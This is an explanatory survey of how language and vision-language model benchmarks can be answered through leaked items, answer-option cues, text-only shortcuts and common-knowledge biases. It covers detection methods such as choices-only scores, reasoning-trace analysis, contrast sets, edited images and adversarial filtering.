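Models can memorize a benchmark's test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models, which have only had pretraining, a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote other test questions that were not in the prompt. Across the whole experiment, it reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA's test questions, with their options and correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of them.

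The paper then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models. On OpenBookQA, its score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. The lower score surely underestimates ERNIE's ability, since it could presumably have answered some of the leaked questions without having seen them. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, a model can memorize an item without using the memory to answer it.

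According to that paper, paraphrased questions, source documents and online discussions of a benchmark can also raise scores. A search for exact copies misses these. Developers can also train on questions that resemble a benchmark's. A model that had practiced on VSI-Bench's templates would already favor "2" at the start. Its zero-shot score would then partly reflect a pattern from the benchmark, and its gain would be smaller.

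The evidence for leaks in visual benchmarks is less direct. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* compared multimodal models with the language models they were built on. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its underlying language model scored 25.7%. The paper attributes the difference to test items that leaked into the multimodal training data. But the same language model scored 35.1% with two solved examples in its prompt, so about half of the gap may be due to format.

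*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without their images. After excluding questions whose text contains the answer, the study classed 10% of one dataset and about 5% of another as suspected leaks. It treats these figures as a measure of risk, not proof of leakage, which seems right because a lucky guess or a subtle cue would also count as a suspected leak.

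The simplest precaution is to use a model released before the benchmark, as Asadi and colleagues did for their super-guesser. This protects the designer's own test, but not a comparison with the blind score of a newer model such as GPT-4o.

Blind (text-only) scores are also poor at detecting leaks. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained a multimodal model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, on MMStar's test items. After three passes through the data, its text-only score rose from 19.4% to 30.5% with one training method but fell to 8.7% with another. Its score with images rose from 37.8% to over 50% in both cases. Editing the images so that a different option became correct was a much better way to detect the leak. The original model did better on the edited questions than on the originals, while every version trained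 on the test items did worse on them.

### A small gain may reflect a weak test

Brown and colleagues describe the score after training as a lower bound on what a stronger model could learn. Their MMMU result depends on the metric. The average probability of the correct option fell by 0.7 points, but the accuracy of the model's top choice rose by 5.4 points, about as much as the gain on MMStar.

The comparison between MMMU and VSI-Bench isn't entirely fair either. Brown and colleagues tested 847 multiple-choice questions from MMMU, so each copy of the model trained on fewer than 700 examples spread over 30 subjects. VSI-Bench provided about six times as many examples, from a handful of templates. To see how much the difference in size matters, a designer could repeat the test on 847 random questions from VSI-Bench.

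The choice of model affects the results for individual questions. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only about 60% of the thousand questions with the largest gains stayed the same. No text-only model can find a cue that depends on combining the text with the image, a problem Feng and colleagues demonstrated with their code words.

### Reading the two scores together

In this table, a zero-shot score is high if it is clearly above chance and above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The examples fit this definition only roughly. MMMU counts as high because of GPT-4o's score, not Qwen2-7B's, and CV-Bench's zero-shot score of 47.3 is only modestly above its chance level of 41.8.

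| Zero-shot score | Gain | What a designer may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small (MMStar) | This model found few cues in the text | Whether a stronger model would find more, and whether cues combine text and image |
| Low | Large (VSI-Bench) | The benchmark's questions teach a model to answer without the image | Whether the gain comes from answer format, shared scenes, facts about the world or accidents of the dataset |
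| High | Small (MMMU) | Models can answer many questions without learning from the benchmark first | Whether they use general knowledge, leaked items or earlier training on similar questions |
| High | Large (CV-Bench) | Both sources probably contribute | How much each contributes, which needs the scores of individual questions |

A low zero-shot score with a large gain is also a reason to be cautious about future models, because developers may train those models on similar questions, as Brown and colleagues did with their video model.

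## Reading the questions and the model's reasoning

A partial-input score can show that a cue exists but not what it is. To identify the cue, a designer has to read the items, see what people can do with the same restricted input, and examine the reasoning that models write. Most of this research concerns multiple-choice tests, where researchers hide the question, show a model only the answer options, and call its accuracy the choices-only score.

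### Ruling out absurd endings

*CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) is a common-sense test of 2,801 items. Each gives the start of a short description and four possible endings, only one of which makes sense. Most of the item writers were computer science students, who earned extra credit for items that fooled a BERT model. They could earn the same credit again if an item still fooled the model after the model had trained on other submissions, which discouraged them from leaving simple patterns in their writing.

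BERT scored 67.5% when trained and tested on the full items and 52.2% when trained and tested on the endings alone. GPT-1, another early language model, scored 62.3% and 53.4%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the endings were clearly informative.

Chen and colleagues accepted that artifacts might explain part of this, for instance if correct endings tended to have a certain length. But they also noticed that many wrong endings were ridiculous on their own. In one, a man picks up his phone to call his mother and tell her that he doesn't have his phone. In another, somebody kicks a field goal, celebrates by turning into a fish and then quits football. They argued that rejecting such endings without reading the premise is part of common sense.

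This seems right for those two endings. People don't turn into fish in any dataset, and a competent reader would use that fact. But Chen and colleagues didn't count how many items had endings like these, so we can't tell how much of the 52.2% they explain. A designer could find out by sampling the items the endings-only model got right and noting what reveals each answer. Even if the cue is legitimate, an item with three absurd endings is weak, because nobody needs the premise to answer it.

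### Working out the question from the options

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four large language models, all now outdated, only the answer options from ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (endings for everyday situations). The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 33 points.

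They then tested several explanations. To check for memorization, they kept the question but put the correct answer in all four positions, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat guessing. The models barely beat guessing with this prompt or two similar ones. Next, they had models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was lower than when the models saw all four options together, so the models were probably comparing options as well as judging each one.

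Finally, they asked the models to write the missing question and answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as the ordinary choices-only prompt. The researchers read a sample of the questions that LLaMA-2 wrote for ARC. In 43 cases, the model had written an answerable question and picked the correct option, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. But the researchers had told the model to write a question, so it may not work one out when it is only asked to pick an option.

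Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can examine the reasoning as well as the answers. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. All of the models beat chance when they saw only the answer choices, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC this way. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included, but in only 15 when it was missing. Letting models reason for longer barely raised their choices-only scores.

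The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces, the text that models write before answering. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model answering ARC without the questions, and half of them led to a correct answer. One researcher sorted the strategies into five kinds, and a trace could use several. Another researcher independently labeled 20 traces and agreed on 93% of the labels.

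| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Picking "need energy to survive" because it is true of all living things |
| Eliminating options | Rejecting an option in which spiders eat grass and rabbits eat mice |
| Spotting patterns | Noticing that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guessing that the question is about how to get reliable results |
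| Shallow cues | Picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

Balepur and colleagues consider only the shallow cues clearly problematic. These cues were significantly more common in traces that led to a wrong answer on ARC, but not on MMLU. The researchers also compared the questions that models inferred with the real ones. When the model picked the correct answer on ARC, its inferred question matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

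The five kinds are harder to separate than they look in the table. In one item, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model looked for the odd one out and found two candidates, since trees are the only renewable resource and aluminum is the only metal. It chose trees because renewable resources are a common topic on school tests. This choice relied on knowledge of which resources are renewable, which is what the item tests, and on knowledge of what test writers like to ask, which is only useful on a test.

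### Replacing the options with free answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat a model's success from the answer options alone as a defect of the multiple-choice format. On a multiple-choice item, a model has to separate one correct answer from a few wrong ones, while people who use language models need them to produce an answer. To find out how easily the answers can be told apart, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone and scored it on held-out items from the same benchmark.

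| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, with ten options | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. When prompted models see only the answer choices, they score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But after fine-tuning, the choices-only score was higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of its additional wrong options.

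Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching instead. The model sees the question without options and writes a free answer. A second model, given the question and the reference answer, decides whether the response matches the reference. On mathematics problems, where a rule-based program could check the free answers, they used Scott's π, which corrects for chance much like Cohen's κ, to measure how well each scoring method agreed with the program's verdicts. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, while multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached 0.26. DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference.

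They also had people grade answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, models scored over 20% lower than on the multiple-choice version, and several models changed rank.

The two groups disagree partly because they studied different things. Given only the answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning. Much of that 18-point difference presumably comes from how the options were written. The reasoning traces came from models that were only prompted. A frontier model may well reconstruct some questions on a benchmark whose wrong options also have a recognizable style.

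*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) replies to Chandak and colleagues with a narrower definition of a shortcut. An item has a shortcut only if models pick the correct option without seeing the question and the question they infer doesn't match the original. This definition lowers the share of TruthfulQA items with a shortcut from 83% to 6%.

That rule is rather generous, because a model that guesses the question still hasn't read it. *BenchMarker* also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so models may have remembered some of the questions instead of inferring them. The true share of items with an illegitimate cue is probably between the two figures. The same lead author wrote both studies of choices-only reasoning, so *BenchMarker* isn't independent support for them.

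Answer matching also has drawbacks. Many questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single, specific answer, they lost more than half of them, and a larger share of those left were about science and engineering.

Long answers may also be harder to match to a correct answer. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used three models to grade free-form descriptions of errors in scientific papers by how closely they agreed with the correct description. Some of the graded models shifted two or three ranks depending on the grader, and graders tended to favor models from their own family, so the researchers kept multiple choice.

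*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also keeps multiple choice, but draws the options from a pool of answers for a group of questions. A model checks whether any other answer in the pool would also be fully correct.

Free-form answers only remove cues in the options, so they wouldn't stop a model from answering "2" to every counting question in VSI-Bench. Answer matching is still the better choice if a designer wants to claim that a model can produce correct answers and the questions have short, unique answers. For a claim about knowledge, multiple choice can be good enough if the designer reports the choices-only score and reads a sample of the items the model gets right from the choices alone.

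### Giving people the same restricted input

A designer can test whether competent readers use a cue by giving people the same input the model gets. Students who saw reading-comprehension questions without the passages could use the cues, but on PRISMM-Bench the cue barely helped people.

Its items come from inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in real papers, such as a chart of counts whose error bars extend below zero. In the main task, a model sees the relevant part of the paper and picks the correct description of the inconsistency from four options. Selch and colleagues recruited eight people with research experience in computer science. Each person answered ten questions twice, first seeing only the options and a generic question asking what the inconsistency was, and then with the paper or an excerpt.

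Without the paper, people got 27.5% right, close to the 25% expected by chance. Four models that saw the same options got between 47.8% and 70.1%. With only 80 human answers, the margin of error is about 10 points, which is too small to explain the gap. People got 77.5% right when they had the relevant excerpt, so the questions were answerable.

The models were probably reacting to the wording of the options, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had drafted and human annotators had then refined. When Selch and colleagues converted the options to a rigid structured format, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without the paper fell from 70.1% to 37.3%. Its score with the excerpt also fell, from 81.6% to 65.8%, so the new format may be harder to read. But the much larger drop without the paper suggests that the model had relied mostly on style when it answered without the paper.

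Human failure alone wouldn't have established this. A model might predict better than a researcher which mistakes are common in papers, using a real-world regularity that people don't know. Human success is ambiguous too, because people who are good at tests also pick the odd one out. It therefore helps to ask participants how they chose, as Powers and Wilson did with their students.

### Judging how a correct answer was reached

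A model can also reach a correct free-response answer by a method that the question wasn't meant to reward. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this on difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a solution invalid if an essential step replaces the reasoning being tested with guessing, searching or an unsupported claim.

The task in one problem was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it fit, and stopped. It never computed the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out. Ren and colleagues do accept trying candidates where that is a recognized method and the check is conclusive. They judge a technique by the role it plays in the solution.

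Twenty-one experts with PhDs in the relevant field reviewed 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each solution went to one expert, who didn't know whether an automatic checker had flagged it. The experts judged 35.2% of the solutions invalid. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how common invalid solutions are in general.

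To get an estimate, they used the experts' labels to calibrate a panel of three models, which then judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The panel flagged 8.2% of correct answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 44.1% of those by GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. It flagged around 20% for most of the other models. On easy textbook problems, the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions.

Ren and colleagues call the figures for the difficult problems lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the solutions that experts judged invalid. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts accepted. For a model that rarely uses invalid methods, these false alarms could outnumber the misses, so it is safer to treat the figures as rough estimates.

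The verdicts also depend on the construct, sometimes more than the paper's examples suggest. In its main mathematical example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied neighboring primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as invalid because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended derivation. But a number has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves the answer is correct. The method is a shortcut only if the problem was meant to test something other than finding the primes.

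They are clearer elsewhere about what the questions are meant to measure. An early version of their checker flagged 75.5% of solutions to questions that test recall, and they advise against using it on such questions because recalling the answer is the intended method.

They also tested four prompts that forbade the shortcuts. With the strictest, the accuracy of three models fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and valid fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. This is some evidence that the models could not derive the answers they had guessed, because otherwise this share should have risen.

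### How far to trust written reasoning

A model's written reasoning may not describe what determined its answer. This matters less for Ren and colleagues than for the choices-only studies, because an expert can check whether a written solution establishes its answer regardless of what happened inside the model. But a designer who wants to know which cue a model used needs to know what caused its choice, and the written reasoning may be a justification for an option the model already favored.

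Checking a written solution still takes expertise. Ren and colleagues found that an automatic judge tended to accept prose that looked like a derivation. In one solution, the model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

In their 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on the choices-only traces:

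- Models mostly kept the same answer when they were allowed to reason first.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time.
- On 42 items that models had answered correctly, the researchers made an obvious change, such as duplicating the correct option or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either switched their answer or mentioned the change.

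They describe the traces as "soft evidence", which seems fair because the checks are fairly weak. If a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, the reasoning may not have influenced the answer. A justification written after the fact would also name the chosen option clearly. A model that points out a banana listed among scientific purposes might still not mention that it prefers longer options.

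The 83% and 9% have the same problem. The models may have inferred the question and then answered it, or they may have chosen an option first and then written a question to fit it. The second process would produce a similar gap, because a question written to fit the correct option would match the original more often than one written to fit a wrong option.

Traces are more useful for suggesting what to test. In one ARC question, the task is to choose the best demonstration of an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat) from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine, and the reason given in its trace was that the other three belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen. The model then picked the glass bottle,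 because it grouped the other three as things that heat or preserve.

This supports the explanation in the trace, though it is only one item. The repaired item still has an odd one out, but it is now a wrong answer. A model that relied on this cue would therefore do worse than chance on items repaired this way. To make the cue uninformative, a designer would need the odd one out to be correct about as often as any other option.

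## Changing the cue or the correct answer

When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, they changed which option was the odd one out, and the model's answer changed too. A designer can test any editable cue in the same way, by changing the cue, keeping the correct answer fixed, and checking whether the model's answer changes. A designer can also keep the cue and change the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct, as Srikanth and Rudinger did when they rewrote SNLI's premises and kept the hypotheses.

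| Edit | A model that relies on the cue | A model that relies on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cue, keep the correct answer | Changes its answer, often to the one the cue now suggests | Keeps its answer |
| Change the correct answer, keep the cue | Keeps its old answer, which is now wrong | Switches to the new correct answer |

Either edit can mislead when used alone. A model that always answers "yes" keeps its answer when the cue changes, even though it isn't using any evidence. When the evidence changes instead, a model that can't detect small details keeps its old answer, though it may not be using the cue.

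### Moving a cue in the logs of AI agents

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, moved a cue in Who&When Pro, a benchmark about debugging AI agents. When an agent fails a task with many steps, the benchmark tests whether another model, called a judge, can find the step that went wrong. To make items with known answers, the benchmark's creators added an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step, so that the agent made a mistake there, and then let the run continue.

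One of the agents, ALFAgent, plays text games about household tasks. In one run, it looks for a book and finds a drawer empty. At the next step, it writes that "the book has been accounted for" and heads to the sofa to put the book down. A judge should catch this error by comparing the step with earlier ones.

ALFAgent's logs include its reasoning, but the reasoning fields are empty after the step where the benchmark's creators inserted an error. In 310 of the 311 runs, the faulty step is the last one with any reasoning, so a rule that picks that step is right 99.7% of the time without reading the text. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, was right 58.8% of the time. The empty fields are an artifact of how the creators inserted the errors, and there is no reason to expect them when an agent fails on its own.

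To see whether judges used the cue, Xu and Gao filled all 6,540 empty fields with sentences stating the purpose of each action. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the sentences without being told which step was faulty. In every run, the reasoning now continued to step 30, the final step, but the position of the error did not change. They tested zero-shot judges and two small models. They fine-tuned each small model twice on the benchmark's answers and always scored it on tasks left out of its training.

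| Judge | Original logs | With added reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the zero-shot judges lost at most 9. A leaderboard based on the original logs would have put the fine-tuned judges 41 points ahead of GPT-4.1.

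Xu and Gao ran controls to check whether the added text had confused the judges for other reasons. A simple classifier that reads one step at a time, and so can't tell where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points on the same edited logs. Adding a generic sentence to each step after the error, which extended the reasoning, lowered the fine-tuned judges' scores by 1 to 59 points, while adding it to each step before the error did not lower scores in the two fine-tuned models they checked. Most of the loss seems to come from moving the point where the reasoning ends.

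### The cue-following rate

Xu and Gao also measured how often a judge's answer moves to wherever the cue now points. Let f(X) be the judge's answer for a run X, c(X) the step that the cue points to, and τ(X) the edited run. Let D be the set of runs where the judge originally gave the cue's answer and the edit moved the cue. The cue-following rate is

F = Pr[ f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X)) | X ∈ D ].

A judge that tracks the cue exactly has a rate near 1. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0, because none of their 361 answers in D moved to step 30.

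The fine-tuned judges also had low cue-following rates. The highest was 26 of 310, or 8.4%, for a judge whose accuracy fell from 100% to 2.3%. Its answers had moved mostly to step 29. In the original logs, the reasoning always stopped before the final step, so the judge may have learned never to answer step 30. A low cue-following rate therefore doesn't rule out reliance on the cue, and Xu and Gao recommend reporting the change in accuracy alongside it.

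Some cues, such as wording, can't be tested by moving them. The classifier that reads one step at a time found the faulty step in all 311 original runs, so the wording of that step is enough to identify it. Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the two judges don't use the wording, because the classifier still found 273 of 285 faulty steps after the paraphrase. An edit has to remove most of a cue before it can show that a model doesn't need it. The wording also may not be an artifact. Xu and Gao point out that the faulty step might state its mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to spot it.

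### Paired images

Researchers in visual question answering have long used the opposite edit, which keeps the cue and changes the correct answer. For *Yin and Yang* (2015), people rearranged clipart scenes until the answer to a yes/no question about each scene flipped. The question, including any cue in its wording, stayed the same.

A model that ignores the picture must give the same answer for both scenes in a pair, so it will be right on about half of the single scenes but never on both scenes of a pair. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) therefore also counts the pairs in which both answers are correct, and notes that this is the only metric on which guessing from the question scores zero.

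*Yin and Yang* calls this kind of edit nearly impossible with real photographs. Goyal and colleagues instead had workers search for a similar photograph that gave the same question a different answer, which produced the dataset VQA v2. They trained three visual models on the older, unbalanced data and tested them on the new pairs. All three scored 6 to 7 points lower than on the old test data. A model given only the questions dropped by about as much, from 48.2% to 41.4%. One of the visual models gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. Training it on paired photographs improved these figures modestly, to 49.4% and 17.7%.

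The paired photographs are least useful where the cue is strongest. Workers could not find a second photograph with a different answer for 22% of the questions, often because the alternative answer is rare. In about 9% of the pairs they did find, the most common answer was the same for both photographs.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues extended the idea to text and recommended it for new datasets. A contrast set is a small group of items made by editing one test item slightly, usually so that its correct answer changes. For example, one item asks whether a sentence about two chow dogs facing each other is true of a pair of images. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false but keeps most of the original wording, including whatever cues it contains.

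"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that a dataset's creators write the edits to its test examples, since they know what it is meant to test. It also advises against checking the edits on a model while writing them, because the set would then reflect that model's particular weaknesses. An edit typically took one to three minutes, so a thousand took about a week of work.

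Researchers edited items from ten datasets and tested models that were strong at the time. On DROP, which asks questions about numbers and events in a passage, the score fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones. On film reviews, it fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The edited items weren't much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on items that somebody else had edited, they scored 0.4 points lower than on the originals for the reviews and at most 6.8 points lower for three other datasets.

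"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" reports contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. This measure is stricter for larger sets, and a model can score low just because it makes many unrelated mistakes, so it helps to compare its score with what independent mistakes would produce.

In their grammar test, the last phrase of "They demanded talks with local US commanders" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its mistakes were independent, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. It therefore got exactly one right in roughly three quarters of the pairs, which is what happens when a parser attaches the phrase to the same word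 both times. On the film reviews, consistency was 77.8%, close to the 79% expected from independent mistakes, so there is little sign of a fixed preference.

Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can only reveal failures. A model that passes may still rely on a cue that none of the edits changed.

### Images that contradict common knowledge

Image editors have since made it practical to change one detail of a picture, and researchers have used them to test cues that hold in the real world. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on pictures of dogs with five legs, Adidas logos with four stripes, and chessboards with missing pieces.

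All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On altered ones, they averaged 25% on yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and 17% on counting questions. They scored lowest on animals and game boards, at about 2% each. Of their answers to the counting questions, 76% would have been right for the familiar version. GPT-5, released later, reached 31%.

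A wrong answer of "four" doesn't prove that the model relied on its knowledge, since it might just count badly. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using mostly small counts. Its 554 pairs of images each differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Miscounting alone should have spread the errors over several numbers, but 77% of them were the usual count.

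Ranking the models on the ordinary images alone would have been misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on them (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered images, where the open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6%. Reasoning was turned off for these scores. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered images by about 4 points on average. Larger models that can zoom in or reason for longer may improve more.

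Vo and colleagues examined where one small open model loses information about the number of legs. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's vision component, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals, so it didn't use information that was available to it. But it also scored only 66% on the much plainer task of telling four rectangles from five, so part of the error came from counting.

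Making the subject less familiar also raises accuracy. This changes the cue and keeps the correct answer, so it combines the two kinds of edit. Removing the background from the altered images, or cropping to the relevant part, raised the five models' average from 17% to 38%. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) flipped some of the same images and used aliases in the prompts. All 14 models it tested improved, and their average accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.7%. These gains suggest that the models have some ability to count.

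A model may also answer "four" because the question suggested it. In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations with questions where the image supports one option, a misleading statement in the prompt supports another, and common knowledge supports a third. They also ask the question without the image to check that the model has the expected belief. Most of the 11 open models they tested followed common knowledge more often than the misleading text.

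The problem extends beyond counting legs. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 85% of questions about altered industrial images but only 32% of those about altered medical images. For the medical images, 66% of its answers matched what one would normally expect to see.

### When knowledge should give way to evidence

Dogs have four legs, and a competent reader knows this, so "four" is the sensible answer when a sofa hides half of the dog. That answer is wrong only when the picture clearly shows five. The designer should therefore keep the ordinary items, add altered ones such as a five-legged dog, and report the two scores separately.

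How clear the evidence has to be depends on how rare the exception is. By Bayes' rule,

odds of five legs, given the image = (odds of five legs beforehand) × P(image | five legs) / P(image | four legs).

Suppose one dog in 100,000 has five legs. A blurry photo in which the fifth "leg" could be a tail might be ten times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds are still about 10,000 to 1 in favor of four, so sticking with four is reasonable. A sharp photo with five separate legs might be a million times as likely if the dog has five, which makes the odds about 10 to 1 in favor of five.

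Models in *CounterCount* did worse when a part had been removed from an image than when one had been added. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of images with something added. A leg that seems to be missing in a photograph is often hidden behind another one, which may partly explain the difference. This explanation is limited, though, because the researchers had checked that the edited regions were fully visible.

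A model might also treat an animal's fifth leg as an editing mistake and report the number of legs the real animal would have. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by telling the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what was visible. Average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. So a different reading of the question may have caused a few of the errors, but it did not cause most of them.

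### Limits of edited items

An edit can introduce a new cue. Vo and colleagues always added exactly one leg, so a model that had learned this could answer "three" for every bird and "five" for every mammal without counting. *CounterCount* avoids this by adding and removing different numbers of parts. A designer should also mix the altered images with ordinary ones and check whether traces of the editing, such as unusual textures, reveal which images were altered. Gardner and colleagues recommend keeping contrast sets out of the training data, since a model trained on them could learn new shortcuts from the edits.

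People who make altered images have to check them by hand, because the editing models are biased toward familiar designs, just like the models under test. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four.

Even good edits are unnatural, so a designer has to give up some realism to control what changes. Alzahrani and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic images are unnatural, and argue that real photographs differing in only one count are exceedingly hard to find. Goyal and colleagues used real photographs, but the two in a pair usually differ in other ways too, which makes it harder to say why a model's answer changed.

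Accuracy on altered images is a poor estimate of how often a model will be wrong in ordinary use. Very few dogs have five legs, so a model that always answers "four" will rarely be wrong about how many legs a dog has. The score matters more if the user is looking for exceptions, as when checking for counterfeit logos or reading medical scans.

People miss unexpected details too, especially when they are in a hurry. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people images of animals for a fixed time and then asked how many legs each animal had.

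| Viewing time | Correct on altered images | Gave the usual number on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |

With a very short look, people make the same kind of mistake as the models, but much less often, and the mistake nearly disappears when they have two seconds to look. The models had no comparable time limit.

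The human score of 97.5% on altered images in *CounterCount* is the accuracy of a majority vote among 25 annotators per image, so the accuracy of individual annotators could be much lower. If each annotator were right only 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would still be right on about 98% of the images. The majority vote does show that the images are clear enough to have an agreed answer. To compare a model with a typical person, a designer should report the average accuracy of individual annotators.

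## Filtering out predictable items

Good edits take people a lot of time. Adversarial filtering is an automatic alternative in which a designer trains a model to predict a dataset's correct answers, then removes or replaces the items the model predicts easily. The designer hopes those are the items with artifacts.

### Replacing wrong endings in SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method soon after other researchers had found the cues in SNLI. Their dataset has 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption and the start of the next, such as a woman sitting down at a piano on a stage, and offers four endings. The correct ending, in which the woman puts her fingers on the keys, comes from the real next caption. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 candidates per question, and a filter chose among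 them:

1. Assign each question a few of the candidates as wrong endings.
2. Split the questions at random and train classifiers on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers spot with candidates that fool them.
4. Repeat with new random splits until the classifiers stop getting worse.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Zellers and colleagues had deliberately limited the classifiers to stylistic features, such as length and word choice. They left in events that are unlikely in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose, though they note that a broader definition of artifacts might include these. A designer therefore decides what counts as an artifact partly by choosing which features the filter uses.

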